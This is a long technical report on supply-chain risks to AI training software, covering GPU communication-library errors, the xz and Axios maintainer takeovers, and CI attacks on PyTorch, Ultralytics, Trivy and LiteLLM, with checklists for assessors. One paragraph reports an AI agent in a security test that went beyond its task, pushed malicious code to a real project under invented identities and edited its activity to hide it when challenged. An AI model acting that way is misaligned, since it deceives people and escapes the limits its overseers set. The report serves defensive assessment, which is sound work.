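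2. GPU 2 sends 6 to GPU 3, which adds its own 6 and gets 12.
3. GPU 3 sends 12 to GPU 4, which adds its own 8 and gets 20.
4. GPU 4 sends 20 to GPU 1, which passes it on to GPU 2, which passes it on to GPU 3.

A real gradient has billions of numbers, so NCCL splits it into pieces and starts each piece at a different GPU to use all the connections at once. NCCL can also send data along other routes, such as trees.

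Now suppose GPU 3 gets 13 in the second step instead of 12. The total becomes 21 and the average 5.25. With a learning rate of 0.1, every GPU lowers the weight by 0.525 instead of 0.5. All four copies of the model still match, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the error. An error during the copying in step 4 would be easier to catch, because it could leave some GPUs with 20 and others with a different number.

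An error of size e in one addition changes the average over N GPUs by only e/N, so a single faulty chip in a run of 10,000 has little effect unless its errors are large. But a flaw in NCCL is present on every chip. If each of the N − 1 additions in the ring is too high by e, the average is wrong by

(N − 1)e / N,

which is 0.75e for four GPUs and almost e for 10,000. The same is true of a flaw in cuBLAS or cuDNN that makes every chip's gradient too high by e, since averaging wrong numbers doesn't correct an error they all share.

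Many large runs divide the weights among the GPUs instead of keeping a full copy on each. Each GPU then receives the totals for its own share, updates those weights and sends them to the other GPUs as needed. A wrong total still affects the whole model, because the other GPUs use the weights that were updated with it.

NCCL has had bugs that corrupt data. One affected some low-latency kernels when data wasn't aligned in memory, and NVIDIA fixed it in version 2.30.3. Version 2.31.2 fixed another, which could occur when several communication buffers shared one block of memory. Both bugs involved symmetric memory, a feature for faster communication that not every run uses. A run on an older version may have been affected if that feature was on.

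### What a framework install brings with it

Most people get these libraries automatically when they install PyTorch. Its Linux wheel lists Nvidia's packages as dependencies, and Python's installer fetches them from PyPI. From version 2.11, the default install includes CUDA 13.0 on both x86 and Arm processors, according to PyTorch. Whoever runs the machine installs the driver separately, and the new default may fail on a machine whose driver supports only CUDA 12.

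A list of Python packages therefore leaves out the driver and the CUTLASS kernels that PyTorch's developers compile into the framework's own files. On rented machines, the cloud provider may also add code. Google Cloud offers a package of NCCL plugins that customers install from Google's repository after getting NCCL from Nvidia's. One of the plugins loads automatically with NCCL 2.28.7 or later.

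The same machine may also have separate copies of NCCL in the operating system, the container and the Python environment. An assessor can find out which copy a job is using by listing the library files the running process has loaded. This is more reliable than reading an installation script.

### How Nvidia's choices bind PyTorch

A decision about a closed library can affect users of an open framework, as happened with Volta, a generation of GPUs that Nvidia launched in 2017. PyTorch's maintainers wanted to include cuDNN 9.15.1, which doesn't support Volta. They therefore dropped Volta from version 2.11's prebuilt packages for CUDA 12.8 and 12.9, and told affected users to switch to the CUDA 12.6 packages or build the framework themselves. Version 2.12 dropped the CUDA 12.8 packages altogether, and 2.14 was the last version with prebuilt CUDA 12.6 packages. Moving to CUDA 13 wouldn't help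 because it doesn't support Volta either.

This was partly PyTorch's own decision, since it could have kept an older cuDNN for everyone. Frontier developers no longer train on Volta chips, but the same thing could happen with a newer generation. A developer might then have to choose between keeping its chips and getting a fix that exists only in the new library.

PyTorch is also giving up an open alternative to some of Nvidia's code, the linear algebra library MAGMA, developed mainly at the University of Tennessee. In version 2.11, PyTorch stopped using MAGMA for three operations on Nvidia GPUs, even when a user asks for it, and switched them to Nvidia's closed libraries cuBLAS and cuSOLVER. It did this for speed, and one operation became between 2 and 400 times faster. PyTorch's *pypi torch 2.12.0* lists more operations that have lost the MAGMA option. These operations aren't central to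 most language model training, although some optimisers use them. Still, each removal leaves users with one fewer way to check Nvidia's results.

On 28 October 2026, PyTorch 2.15 made a rewritten "NCCL backend" the default (PyTorch, 2026). The backend is PyTorch's own code, and it determines when to call NCCL and what to do if a call stalls. Nvidia's library still moves and adds the numbers. The new backend first appeared eight weeks earlier in version 2.14, as an option called nccl2.

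Users can return to the old backend by setting TORCH_DIST_USE_NCCL2=0 or choosing "nccl-legacy", according to the PyTorch Foundation. This is a sensible precaution, since the new backend only recently became the default. Switching back would help with a bug in PyTorch's rewrite but not with one in Nvidia's NCCL library, which both backends call. A developer would need a different version of NCCL to avoid a bug in the library itself.

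A training script may not show which backend a run used. Red Hat's *PyTorch distributed is changing and TorchComms is why* (2026) describes a setting that sends communication through torchcomms, the library that nccl2 came from, while the script still specifies "nccl". An assessor needs the script, the PyTorch version, the environment variables and the configuration.

### What a user can check without the source

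The easiest way to check a file is to verify its signature or hash, though neither shows what the code does. A matching hash, or checksum, shows that the file is the one the publisher listed. Google Cloud, for instance, publishes hashes for its NCCL releases. Nvidia signs its Linux packages, so an installer can reject a file that someone altered in transit.

A signature also protects users only if the signing key stays secret. In February 2022, intruders stole data from Nvidia that included two code-signing certificates, and criminals used the certificates to sign Windows malware. The certificates had expired, but Windows could still accept drivers signed with them. In April 2022, Nvidia began replacing the keys for its Linux packages, though it didn't link the change to the theft in its notice.

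With NCCL, a developer can go further and build the library from public source. NVIDIA's *NCCL* gives the commands, and points users who don't want to build it to Nvidia's "official and tested builds". A developer who builds it privately doesn't have to trust Nvidia's build machines, but still has to trust Nvidia's compiler, much of which is closed source.

Comparing a library with a second implementation is more informative, because it tests what the code does. A developer could have NCCL and Gloo, another communication backend that PyTorch (2017) supports, each add 2, 4, 6 and 8, and check that both return 20. They could also compare cuDNN's attention with PyTorch's own. Realistic tests must allow for rounding, and they can miss an error that appears only at certain sizes or on certain chips.

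The second implementation also has to be independent. A Triton kernel and a cuBLAS kernel come from different projects, but both normally rely on Nvidia's driver and low-level compiler tools, so a flaw in those could affect both. Running the calculation on a CPU or another maker's chip avoids this problem but is slower.

NCCL 2.31.2 includes a check that can compare driver versions and NCCL settings across the machines in a job and report memory errors. The check could find a machine that missed an update, but it wouldn't find a flaw that every machine shares.

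### Security bulletins and recent vulnerabilities

Nvidia announces vulnerabilities in security bulletins. It said that from 1 October 2026 it would publish these only on GitHub, in machine-readable formats, but in the same notice it promised to keep them on its product security website as well. GitHub is the safer place to watch because it is included in both statements.

The CUDA Toolkit contains the runtime, cuBLAS and many programming tools, and several of its recent flaws are in parts that a training step doesn't use. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025), published on 23 September, covered 11 vulnerabilities in two tools for examining compiled GPU programs and in nvJPEG, a library for handling images. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in nVidia CUDA Toolkit and nvJPEG* (2025) rated three of these flaws as low severity.

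A more serious flaw followed on 20 January 2026. It let an attacker run code through Nsight, a programming tool for Windows, and scored 7.3 out of 10, in the "high" range, according to AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Merlin) Products January 2026 Security Update Advisory* (2026). Frontier training, however, runs on Linux. The bulletin of 3 November 2026 concerned nvJPEG again. An attacker could make a program divide by zero and crash, according to stack.watch's *NVIDIA*, which draws on the US National Vulnerability Database. A language model training run would not need nvJPEG unless the model was also being trained on images.

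The driver matters more, because every job on the machine uses it and it has high privileges. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)* describes a flaw in which Nvidia's Linux driver, including versions for data-centre GPUs, could reuse memory it had already released. An attacker who can already run a program on a machine can sometimes use this kind of bug to take over the machine, which is especially dangerous when several teams share it.

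stack.watch counts 418 vulnerabilities across all Nvidia's products so far in 2026, up from 174 in 2025, and the average score has risen from 6.74 to 7.33. This doesn't show that CUDA is getting less safe. Many of the 2026 entries are for other products, such as storage software, and people may simply be looking harder. Some of them do concern training, though. In October and November, Nvidia disclosed flaws in Megatron-LM and Transformer Engine, its library for low-precision training, that could run an attacker's code when someone loaded a malicious file.

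The site's list of Nvidia products with recorded vulnerabilities has no entry for NCCL or cuDNN, though a flaw in either could be filed under another product. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-4287 PyTorch* (2025) records a low-severity flaw, listed in May 2025, in the PyTorch code that calls NCCL. But the bulletins mainly cover flaws that an attacker could exploit, so a library that adds numbers wrongly may never appear in one. The release notes listed the two NCCL data-corruption bugs, and an assessor should look there for accidental errors of this kind.

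### Trusting one vendor

Nvidia's closed code is arguably not much of a worry. A developer that trains on Nvidia's chips already has to trust the company's hardware and firmware, so using its cuBLAS library doesn't require trusting anyone new. The developer also has a contract with Nvidia and may spend billions of dollars with it, which gives the developer far more influence over Nvidia than over PyTorch's maintainers, who don't owe it anything.

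The weakness of this argument is that trusting Nvidia's intentions is different from trusting its security. An intruder who got into Nvidia's build system could alter the next cuDNN release much more easily than chips already in a data centre. If someone slipped the same change into PyTorch's public code, thousands of people could notice it. Few of them read any given change, but outsiders can't read cuDNN's source code at all. Developers who use closed libraries have to rely on testing and on whatever evidence Nvidia will provide under contract about its build process.

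AMD offers the most direct alternative. Its communication library, RCCL, began as a port of NCCL, and AMD publishes the source and build instructions. Much of the rest of ROCm, AMD's software stack, is open too. PyTorch 2.15 has prebuilt packages for ROCm 10.0 and supports features of AMD's MI450 chips, according to PyTorchKR's *PyTorch 2.15 출시 공지* (2026).

Switching to AMD would replace cuBLAS and cuDNN, but it wouldn't avoid every shared flaw. RCCL, AMD's counterpart to NCCL, could have inherited bugs from it. PyTorch produces much of its AMD code by automatically translating its CUDA code, which can carry over mistakes. AMD's firmware is closed, like Nvidia's.

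Google's TPUs are a more complete technical alternative, since they don't use CUDA, cuDNN or NCCL. However, the TPU-specific part of the XLA compiler comes in a package called libtpu, which Google distributes only in compiled form. A developer that moved to TPUs would rely on Google for the chips, the compiler and often the data centre, and Google also trains competing models.

Moving a frontier run to another maker's chips is a huge job, and no developer would do it just to avoid a library it suspects. Training a small model on both kinds of chip costs much less. If the two runs differ by more than rounding and randomness can explain, the developer has a reason to investigate before starting the large run.

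## Assessing the risk of a maintainer takeover like xz

Nvidia employs the people who write cuDNN, but many smaller packages in a training stack come from volunteers, sometimes only one, whom users know only by username. In a maintainer takeover, an attacker gains the right to approve or release code for such a package by earning trust or hijacking an account. Someone spent more than two years earning trust at xz Utils, while in 2026 attackers took about two weeks to hijack the account of Axios's lead maintainer.

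### How xz Utils got a malicious maintainer

xz Utils is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, and Lasse Collin had maintained it since 2009. Its value to an attacker came from where its code ended up. Debian, Fedora and some other Linux distributions had modified OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to a remote machine, so that it could report its status to systemd, the software that manages services. The modification also loaded xz's library into OpenSSH, although OpenSSH itself doesn't depend on xz.

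According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a first, harmless patch on 29 October 2021. From April 2022, "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens" complained on the mailing list that patches were taking too long and pressed the maintainer, Collin, to hand the project over. Cox thinks the complainers were probably fake identities. Collin answered that he hadn't lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". By 29 June he was calling Jia Tan practically a co-maintainer. The project lacked a second established maintainer, or an organisation behind it, to share the work and help Collin resist the pressure.

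Jia Tan was merging changes directly by 30 December 2022, 14 months after the first patch, and built a release in March 2023. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, found that most of Jia Tan's contributions were documentation and translations, which earned credibility without attracting much scrutiny. Jia Tan also had OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated bug-finding service, send its xz reports to an address Jia Tan controlled. There is no sign that anyone verified Jia Tan's identity. An identity check might have helped, though a well-funded attacker could pass one. Separating the right to publish releases from the right to merge code would have been an easier control.

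On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan merged most of the backdoor, hidden in binary files (not readable as text) in the test folder. A compression library needs damaged archives for testing, and the project's notes already explained that many of these files were handmade and had no source code. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, points out that no test in that version used the new files. The project had no second reviewer for a maintainer's own changes and no rule that test files must come from a script others can rerun.

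The hidden files did nothing without activation code that was only in the release archive, the package that Linux distributions download and build from. Jia Tan published that archive the next day as version 5.6.0. Release archives normally include some generated files that aren't in the public source, so an extra one didn't look suspicious. Reading every line of the public source would not have revealed the activation code. The missing check was an independent comparison of the archive with the source.

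Debian's development version and a beta of Fedora soon included the backdoor. In early March a memory-checking tool began to report errors in xz, and Jia Tan responded with a misleading fix and a revised backdoor in version 5.6.1. Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins had become slow while he was looking into odd behaviour on Debian systems. A failed login took 0.807 seconds with the backdoor and 0.299 without it. Freund traced the extra half-second to the backdoor and alerted Debian on 28 March, 33 days after the release of version 5.6.0.

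No routine check had found it. Half a second stands out in a login, but the same delay while a training job loads its packages would probably go unnoticed. Sampling the code wouldn't have been reliable either. Przymus and Durieux count eight malicious commits in the whole attack, so an auditor who read a random tenth of the project's commits would have had a

1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%

chance of opening at least one of them, and would then have had to recognise what it was.

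### How attackers hijacked Axios in two weeks

Axios is a JavaScript library for sending web requests. *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes the project's post-mortem, in which the lead maintainer describes a deception that began about two weeks before the malicious release. The attackers posed as the founder of a real company and invited the maintainer to a Slack workspace with the company's branding and what were probably fake staff profiles. They then held a video meeting with what seemed to be a group of people, during which the maintainer saw a message that something on their computer was out of date. The maintainer installed the supposed update, which gave the attackers control of the computer and of the account that published Axios on npm, the main package index for JavaScript.

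The attackers published the first malicious version at 00:21 UTC on 31 March 2026, and npm removed it at 03:15. Outsiders noticed within about 40 minutes, but the attackers used the maintainer's account to delete the outsiders' reports. A second maintainer raised the alarm and contacted npm. According to Datadog Security Labs, this person had fewer permissions than the hijacked account, so couldn't revoke its access or stop the attackers from undoing repairs.

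Axios normally published new versions through an automated process on GitHub. Endor Labs found that the attackers bypassed this process by using a stolen access token to publish manually, and that the malicious version matched no commit in the public source. Comparing the release with the source would have exposed the tampering, as it would have at xz.

OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) confirms that an automated workflow for signing the company's macOS apps downloaded and ran the malicious version during those three hours. The workflow had access to the certificate that identifies an app as OpenAI's, so anyone who stole it could have made malware look like ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded from the order of events in the job that the malware probably hadn't stolen the certificate, but the company replaced it anyway. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed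 user data or altered its software. It blamed its own configuration, which referred to an outside component by a movable label instead of an exact commit and set no minimum age for new packages.

The news outlet Axios, which is unrelated to the library, reported in *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026) that Google had linked the wider campaign to a North Korean group. Six weeks later, a different attack reached OpenAI through TanStack, another open-source JavaScript project. In *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), OpenAI again found no evidence of harm to user data or production systems. But the malware had infected two employees' devices and taken a limited set of credentials from internal code repositories, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI confirms security breach in TanStack supply chain attack*. Credentials for a company's internal code could bring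 an attacker closer to model training than access to desktop app signing would.

A rule against installing any package version less than a day old would have kept the malicious Axios release out of OpenAI's workflow. It would not have stopped the xz backdoor, since even a month's wait would have ended three days before the backdoor was discovered. Waiting helps against attackers who steal an account and act before anyone locks them out, but it helps much less against one who has spent two years avoiding attention.

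### Two takeover attempts that maintainers refused

A few weeks after Freund's discovery, the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript projects, described a similar approach. Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam report in *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert* that the Foundation received a series of emails under different names, all urging it to update a popular project to fix unspecified critical vulnerabilities. The senders wanted to become maintainers despite having done little for the project. The Foundation gave none of them access, and it recognised the same pattern at two projects it doesn't host.

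An AI agent made another attempt in July 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well several models could attack a simulated network. The models had internet access, and the developers' misuse filters were turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond the test and proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, but it researched the maintainers and used several invented identities to press for approval. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer refused the code.

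AISI dates all of the unsanctioned activity to four days, 25 to 28 July, whereas the complaints to Collin went on for about two months. The agent's approach was poor, since maintainers have learned from xz to distrust strangers with new accounts and urgent requests. Using AI to build trust slowly would be more worrying. Przymus and Durieux note that Jia Tan already used tools such as grammar checkers to find easy contributions, and that language models could make the years of trust-building take much less effort.

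### A checklist for takeover risk

| Warning sign | What happened at xz or Axios | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A lone maintainer | Collin had nobody to share the work; at Axios, nobody else in the project could lock out the hijacked account | Whether a second person has full administrative rights and is still active |
| An anonymous newcomer with release rights | Jia Tan built a release within 17 months of a first patch | Who can publish, since when, and whether anyone has met them or confirmed their employer |
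| Pressure to hand over | Apparently fake users wore Collin down | Recent demands for new maintainers, and the history of the accounts behind them |
| Binary test files | They hid most of the xz backdoor | Which test uses each file, and whether a second person can regenerate it |
| A release that differs from the source | The xz trigger was only in the archive; the malicious Axios version had no matching commit | Whether anyone other than the publisher compares the two and can explain each difference |
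| Old publishing tokens | A stolen token let the attackers bypass Axios's automated releases | Every token's owner and age, and whether the project still needs it |

Two incidents from October 2026 show why the age of a credential matters. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) traces that month's malicious release of LiteLLM, the second that year, to a leaked key that nobody had revoked. That month, someone also used a developer's GitHub account to replace downloads of a command-line tool from the cloud company OVHcloud with versions that stole secrets. Researchers believe attackers had first compromised the account in March, according to *Hijacked Developer Account Used to Plant Stealer in OVHcloud CLI* (Kovacs, 2026). A project that looks only for break-ins in the past few weeks would miss a compromise that old.

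Most projects that match several rows of the checklist involve no deception. Lone maintainers are common, and so are previously unknown volunteers who do a lot of work. Przymus and Durieux concede that even with hindsight, much of what Jia Tan did looks like the behaviour of an enthusiastic contributor. The checklist is therefore better at finding projects where a takeover would be easy than at finding a takeover in progress. A developer who finds a vulnerable project can act without accusing anyone, for example by paying for a second maintainer.

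### Where an xz-style attempt would most likely succeed

PyTorch would be a difficult target for an attacker like Jia Tan. Someone that productive would easily meet the formal requirements for a maintainer, but would also have to win a vote. The vote is an effective safeguard if the voters know the candidate as a person and not just as a reliable username, so an assessor should ask how they establish that. Even a successful candidate would gain approval rights over only part of the code. Publishing a release takes separate credentials, so an attacker who wanted to add something to the release that isn't in the source would have to be trusted with those credentials too, or steal them.

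PyTorch looks weaker on two rows of the checklist. In June 2026 its random-number code depended on one active maintainer, who could be worn down as Collin was. Contributors already complain about the review queue, so a coordinated campaign to promote a helpful newcomer could pass for ordinary frustration. Comparing a release with its source is also harder than it was for xz, because a wheel contains compiled code and so never looks like its source. An assessor needs the project to provide a list of its binary test files and publishing tokens.

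Google controls merges to JAX, so a stranger would gain little by sending its maintainers angry emails. Outsiders can check JAX's test files, but not who inside Google holds release credentials or how old those credentials are.

Both frameworks also install small packages from other projects. PyTorch has required filelock for years, which stops two programs from changing the same file at once, and JAX has required opt_einsum, which finds an efficient order for multiplying arrays. Nothing suggests that anyone has tampered with either, but they are the kind of package an xz-style attacker would look for. Przymus and Durieux suggest that xz was attractive because a single developer ran it with a community of about ten active people, and because systemd carried it into OpenSSH. Similarly, a small package that PyTorch loads runs in the same process as the training code, so an attacker who controlled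 it wouldn't need to change PyTorch.

A malicious package may be dangerous once installed, even if no program uses it. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a malicious release that used Python startup hooks, which run code whenever Python starts. An assessor should therefore apply the checklist to everything installed in the training container, including packages that don't appear in the training script.

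The number of small packages also helps the attacker, who needs only one. Suppose that an attempt on a package with a tired, lone maintainer has a 10% chance of success. An attacker who runs ten such attempts at once, each under a different name, has a

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

chance of taking over at least one. The 10% is a guess, and the attempts wouldn't be fully independent, because one exposed persona would put other projects on their guard. But running ten personas for two years used to take a team, and language models are making it cheaper.

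An xz-style takeover is therefore most likely to succeed in a package with one overworked maintainer, one or two levels below PyTorch or JAX in the dependency tree, that comes with compiled code or binary test files. A slow takeover also suits the way frontier developers upgrade. A developer that pins its packages and updates them every few months will usually not install a malicious version that is available for only three hours. Such a version is more likely to reach build machines and staff laptops, as happened at OpenAI. A backdoor that stays hidden for months could still be in the current version when the developer next upgrades its training container.

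### Whether company staff make a project a poor target

The risk of a slow takeover like the one at xz mostly doesn't apply to the projects that matter most. PyTorch, JAX and Megatron-LM have paid engineers who can't easily be bullied into handing over their jobs, and no known case resembles xz at a project of that size. But companies still have to worry about insiders, like ByteDance's intern, and about stolen accounts.

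Attackers have hijacked several companies' packages this year, including the OVHcloud tool. In November, they put two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework on PyPI in about half an hour (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*). The case closest to training is PyTorch Lightning, Lightning AI's library for organising PyTorch training code. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44484* (2026) reproduces the company's 30 April warning that versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 contained code that appeared to harvest credentials. The company told users to replace every credential that might have been exposed and rebuild the affected systems. When it updated the warning on 12 May, it still didn't know how the attackers had got in.

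Stolen accounts are also plentiful. The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026) describes a single campaign, in November, that reached at least 1,806 repositories. That count doesn't measure how likely a PyTorch maintainer is to lose an account, since most GitHub accounts can't approve anything important. But it means attackers can now collect accounts in bulk, then look for the few with useful permissions.

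Requiring a second person's approval would have hindered Jia Tan, but it is less dependable against stolen credentials. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the hackers in the October attack used stolen GitHub tokens both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them. A second approval protects against stolen tokens only if it requires something the thief can't do with a token, such as touching a physical security key.

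A large staff should at least make recovery faster, because more people are awake to notice a takeover and respond. This works only if their permissions let them respond, which wasn't the case at Axios. An assessor can ask PyTorch's core maintainers how long they would need on a Sunday night to lock out one of their own accounts and withdraw a release, and whether they have ever tried.

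## Checking a project's build and test automation

An attacker who can't win over a maintainer or steal an account can target the project's continuous integration (CI) machines instead, which can be a more direct way into a release than code review. CI tests an outsider's change by running it before anyone has agreed to merge it. The same system often builds and publishes releases, so it also holds the credentials for doing so. If outside code in a test job can reach those credentials, the attacker can use them to release code that no reviewer would have approved.

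GitHub Actions is by far the most popular CI service for open-source projects, according to Trail of Bits' *We hardened zizmor's GitHub Actions static analyzer* (2026). A project describes each automated task in a file called a workflow, which sets the event that starts the task (the trigger), the machine it runs on and the commands to run.

### Five settings that limit outside code

| Setting | What it controls | Risky choice | Safer choice |
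|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Whether someone must allow an outsider's code to run | Approval only for people who have never contributed | Approval for everyone without write permission |
| Wiping | What remains on a machine after a job | The same machine goes straight on to the next job | Every job gets a new machine, which the system then destroys |
| Token permissions | What a job can do with its token, a temporary credential for the project's GitHub repository | Every job can change the repository | Jobs can only read, except for the few that need to write |
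| Shared caches | Which jobs reuse saved files, such as downloaded packages, to save time | Release jobs reuse files that test jobs saved | Release jobs start with no saved files |
| Third-party actions | Which version of another project's ready-made step a workflow runs | A version label, which its owner can move to different code | A commit hash, which identifies one exact version |

Of these, only approval depends on somebody reading the code every time, and a busy maintainer may approve a change after a glance. Approval should also apply to one exact version of the change, as it does at Megatron-LM, so that a contributor can't get harmless code approved and then replace it.

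Wiping matters because a machine that runs a stranger's code now may run a release job later. Suppose that a machine runs 20 jobs a day and 5% of them use a valuable credential. Malicious code that stays on the machine for a day has a

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

chance of being there for at least one of those jobs. On a machine that the project wipes, the code can reach only what its own job can reach. That may still be too much if the machine sits on a company's internal network.

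It is worth searching separately for pull_request_target, a trigger that starts a workflow when an outsider proposes a change but gives the workflow the project's own permissions. Projects use it for chores that need write permission, such as labelling pull requests. It becomes dangerous when the workflow also runs the outsider's code. According to *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (2026), GitHub's documentation has warned about this combination since 2021, but the service still does nothing to prevent it.

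### How a typo fix led to PyTorch's release keys

In 2023, security researcher Adnan Khan first showed how badly these settings can combine, using one of GitHub's own projects. GitHub lends open-source projects clean machines for CI, but the public repository that produces the software for those machines had self-hosted runners that GitHub didn't wipe. Khan's *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All* describes how a one-character correction made him a contributor, which let his code run on those runners without approval. He kept access to one of them for five days, and GitHub paid him $20,000 for his report. Khan thinks he could very likely have altered the machines that GitHub's customers use, though only GitHub knows whether another safeguard would have stopped him.

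Khan and John Stawinski, a colleague at the security company Praetorian, then found the same weakness in PyTorch, as SecurityWeek reported. PyTorch used GitHub's default setting, which requires approval only for code from people who have never contributed. The researchers corrected a typo in a documentation file. After PyTorch merged the correction, the code in their next pull request ran without anyone's approval.

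The researchers' program ran on self-hosted runners that PyTorch didn't wipe between jobs, so it was still there when trusted jobs ran. Some of those jobs had tokens that could change the repository. The researchers used one to add Stawinski's name to the title of the PyTorch 2.0.1 release on GitHub. They could have attached a malicious download to the release instead.

With their access, they also found long-lived credentials that the project used in its automation. Tokens for two bot accounts gave access to more than 93 repositories in PyTorch's GitHub organisation, and a set of Amazon keys could be used to upload PyTorch releases. Praetorian says this was enough to put code into PyTorch's main copy and publish malicious releases. Earlier pull requests suggested that one bot could propose a change and the other approve it, though the researchers didn't try this. Counting human approvers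 wouldn't reveal this risk, so an assessor should ask which bots can approve code.

Monitoring didn't help either. The researchers deleted the records of their test runs, and they doubted anyone would have noticed the runs anyway, because PyTorch had more than 70 workflows and usually started over ten runs an hour.

Khan and Stawinski reported all this on 9 August 2023 to Meta's bug bounty programme, even though Meta had handed PyTorch to a foundation the year before. On 16 October Meta told them it considered the problem fixed. They disagreed, and the two sides were still discussing repairs in December. Meta paid $5,000 on 15 December, plus 10% because the payment was late. Earlier that year, it had paid another researcher, Marcus Young, $10,000 for a much more limited demonstration, in which he ran code on a single PyTorch runner. Meta therefore had a warning before August.

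Stawinski recommended requiring approval for all outside contributors. PyTorch instead added a layer of other controls, which the researchers hadn't tested when Stawinski published an account of the attack. PyTorch does hold back some outsiders' code today, including that of the contributor who waited a week for a test run in July 2026. That case doesn't show whether PyTorch also holds back code from someone with one merged typo fix, which it failed to do in 2023.

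Besides PyTorch, Legit Security's *GitHub, PyTorch and More Organizations Found Vulnerable to Self-Hosted Runner Attacks* lists Google's framework TensorFlow, the blockchain company Chia Networks, and DeepSpeed, which then belonged to Microsoft. Praetorian's campaign produced dozens of reports and earned more than $250,000 in bounties. Each project made its own repairs, so a good answer from PyTorch doesn't show that DeepSpeed is secure.

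### How attackers published Ultralytics releases twice

The PyTorch researchers only demonstrated an attack, but in December 2024 attackers used CI to publish malware through Ultralytics, a popular Python library for recognising objects in images. They put four malicious versions on PyPI. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 came from the project's own release workflow, while the attackers uploaded 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 directly.

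The weakness was in a workflow that formatted proposed changes. It used the `pull_request_target` trigger and inserted text supplied by an outsider into a command, which let the outsider run code with the project's permissions. The formatting job had no role in releases, but it could write to a cache that the release job later reused. Malicious files therefore got into the package during the build, although the public source was clean.

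The release workflow also had a rule that only one named maintainer could start it. *Hunting for GitHub Actions bugs with zizmor* (Woodruff, 2025) reports that the attackers removed the rule, probably through a bot account whose credentials they had stolen. A rule in a workflow file can't stop anyone who is able to edit the file.

Version 8.3.41 was on PyPI for about 12 hours and 24 minutes, and 8.3.42 for an hour. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) explain in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* that both installed XMRig, a program that mines cryptocurrency. Mining is hard to hide, and Gooding (2024) reports in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* that one user complained of a processor running at full load, while others saw that the code on PyPI didn't match GitHub. Woodruff considers it very lucky that the attackers did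 something so easy to notice. Code that quietly copied credentials could have stayed up much longer.

The attackers used an old PyPI token to publish versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46. The project no longer needed the token because it had moved to Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI gives a particular workflow a short-lived credential for each release. The maintainers had repaired the formatting workflow after the first releases, but they hadn't revoked the token, which the workflow could still read.

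Ultralytics changed its release process in version 8.3.48. NewReleases' *pypi ultralytics 8.3.48* lists package installs that ignore the cache, automatic deletion of old cache files, and separate jobs for checking, building and publishing. Separate jobs keep the publishing credential away from the build, but they wouldn't have stopped the first two releases on their own, because the publishing job uploads whatever the build job produces. Ignoring the cache addresses that attack more directly.

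### From Trivy to LiteLLM in March 2026

Trivy is a tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities, and many projects run it in CI. In late February 2026, attackers stole a powerful token from Trivy's own CI through a pull_request_target workflow, according to Akamai (2026).

Trivy's team discovered the theft and began replacing its credentials, but took several days and didn't cancel all the old ones at the same time. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* explains that anyone with an old credential that still worked could have used it to copy the new ones.

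On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy and moved 76 of the 77 version labels on its GitHub action to malicious code. Projects that referred to the action by label ran that code the next time their tests started, although they had changed nothing. The real scan still ran afterwards, so the results looked normal. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) advises users to refer to actions by their full commit hash and warns them not to rely on GitHub's "Immutable" badge, which appeared beside the moved labels.

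LiteLLM was running an unpinned copy of the scanner Trivy. Its chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), name two other causes in *Security Townhall Updates*: every CI step shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing releases. The scanner needed access to the code it scanned, but not to those credentials.

On 24 March the attackers used the stolen credentials to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI. No malicious code entered the public source. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), people who used the official container image weren't affected because its build pinned its dependencies.

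LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* on the attack (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. The two accounts can't both be right, and the download figures favour PyPI. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. Over 152 minutes, the malicious downloads come to

119,000 / 152 ≈ 780 a minute,

or about 46% of the normal rate, which is plausible if roughly half of all installs fetch the newest version. Over 40 minutes they would come to almost 3,000 a minute, well above the normal rate for all versions together.

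LiteLLM paused releases and rebuilt its release process. It planned to use separate environments for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing, to issue short-lived credentials, and to wait before adopting new versions of other packages. Version 1.83.0, on 30 March, was the first release from the new system.

### TanStack's release pipeline in May 2026

TanStack already published its JavaScript packages with short-lived credentials, so there was no long-lived publishing token to find. On 11 May, attackers still published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026).

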